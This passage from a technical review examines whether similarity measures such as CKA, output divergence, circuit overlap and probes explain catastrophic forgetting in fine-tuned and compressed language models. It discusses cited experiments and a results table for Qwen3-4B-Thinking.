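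High similarity has limits as evidence too. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves that CKA can't determine how training on a task will change a model's last layer. On a single example with activation $a$, the gradient for that layer's weights is $g=e\,a^\top$, where $e$ is the error in each possible output. For examples from two tasks, the gradients overlap by

$$\langle g,g'\rangle=(a\cdot a')(e\cdot e').$$

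CKA depends only on the activations, so it is 1 when two tasks use identical texts, even if their errors are on different output words and the dot product of those errors, $e\cdot e'$, is 0. In that case, training on one task changes the last layer in a direction unrelated to the change that would improve the other.

Sweeney also tested this by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the word that stood for each label. Methods that used only activations chose the best training source 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors chose it 66.7% of the time. Across 100 ordinary text domains, the two kinds of method performed about equally well. The proof means that two models or tasks can have a high CKA and still respond differently to further training. It concerns the last layer and future training, so it doesn't show that CKA fails to detect past forgetting.

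### Measures closer to behaviour

Output divergence compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, so it includes the effects of every later layer. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, it predicted forgetting better than how far activations had moved. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, the reinforcement learning model diverged further from the base model than the SFT model did, yet kept more of its earlier abilities. That paper measured divergence on the benchmarks for those abilities, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment measured it on the new task, which may explain part of the disagreement. Output divergence also doesn't show whether the model's answers got better or worse.

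The same study proposes a measure based on circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. To find a circuit, it runs the model on a chemistry question and on an altered version, for example with a different molecule. Each attention head $h$ then receives a mixture of its two activations:

$$\tilde a_h=(1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}}+m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

An optimiser searches for values of $m_h$ between 0 and 1 that make the model give the altered question's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The heads with $m_h$ near 1 form the circuit. Because the method intervenes on the heads, it tests their effect on the answer, which a similarity score can't do.

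The circuit in the base model had 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit kept 52% of them, and the reinforcement learning model's kept 68%. Each circuit contains about half of all the heads, so a random circuit would also include many of the base circuit's heads: 46% if it were the size of the SFT circuit, and 51% if it were the size of the reinforcement learning circuit. The SFT overlap is only 6 points above chance, compared with 17 points for reinforcement learning. Repeating the search on the base model would show how much of the difference between the base and fine-tuned circuits is noise in the method.

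The circuits also come from questions in the newly trained subject, while the forgetting occurred in other abilities. Changes to a chemistry circuit are only indirect evidence about following instructions or writing code. The study covers only the attention heads of one model, and its reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model rather than the base model. It therefore suggests that circuit overlap may be informative, but it doesn't establish that damaged circuits cause forgetting.

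Probes test a particular ability more directly by checking whether the activations still contain the information it needs. Using the base model's probe without retraining shows whether a fixed readout still works, and training a new probe shows whether the information is still there. The training must be thorough. Tonmoy found that the accuracy of probes trained on small samples with fixed settings could change by up to 28.5 points on identical activations.

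A new probe or stitching map may also find information that the model doesn't use. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) discusses this problem in image classifiers, where a trained map can make two networks appear compatible even when they rely on different visual cues. Matching the activations directly can understate compatibility, because it penalises errors in directions that the later layers don't use. The paper proposes fitting the map on artificial images that the first network can barely distinguish from the originals. If the second network responds to those images differently from the originals, the fitted map works less well on ordinary images, which reveals the disagreement.

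### Preserving geometry during training

If changed geometry causes lost ability, preventing the change should preserve the ability. Tu and colleagues tested something close to this while compressing language models from 16-bit to 4-bit weights. Compression lowers accuracy, so developers often train the compressed model to match the original's output probabilities. Tu and colleagues added a second loss that keeps CKA high between the two models at every selected layer. During training, they scaled this loss to be as large as the loss on the outputs. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

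| Version | AIME25, mathematics (%) | GPQA-D, science (%) | LiveCodeBench, coding (%) | CKA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1.00 |
| Compressed, no further training | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 0.99 |
| Trained to match outputs | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.86 |
| Trained to match outputs and keep CKA high | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.97 |

The compressed model lost 16.7 points in mathematics even though its CKA with the original was 0.99. Training on the outputs then recovered some of that loss, but it moved the last layer's geometry further from the original. Comparing the two versions by CKA would therefore rank the version that is worse at mathematics higher.

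CKA may have understated the damage because Tu and colleagues computed it on whole-layer outputs for all tokens, and massive activations in those outputs can dominate the score. The Procrustes residual might have shown a bigger change with the highest-activation tokens removed.

Adding the CKA loss nevertheless improved all three scores. The mathematics score rose by 3.8 points, about one more correct answer on a test of 30 problems. In a larger model, Nemotron 3 Nano, the CKA loss raised last-layer CKA from 0.740 to 0.985, but scores rose by only 0.4 points in mathematics and 1.4 in coding, and did not improve in science. Tu and colleagues conclude that preserving geometry helps recovery, but they do not claim that higher CKA always means higher accuracy.

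The extra loss also gives the compressed model a training signal at every layer, which could help even if CKA has no special importance. Matching the raw activations at the same layers would test this explanation. DINOv3 provides clearer evidence that restoring an earlier arrangement can restore an ability, though only in a vision model. By contrast, Davari and colleagues changed a classifier's CKA values almost arbitrarily with hardly any loss of accuracy.

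None of these experiments tests forgetting in a fine-tuned language model. A direct test would compare two SFT runs that make equal progress on the new task. One would add a CKA loss computed on general texts, and the other would add a loss that keeps the outputs on those texts close to the base model's. If the CKA run forgot less even when the output probabilities had changed by the same amount in both runs, that would be good evidence that internal geometry affects forgetting independently of the outputs.
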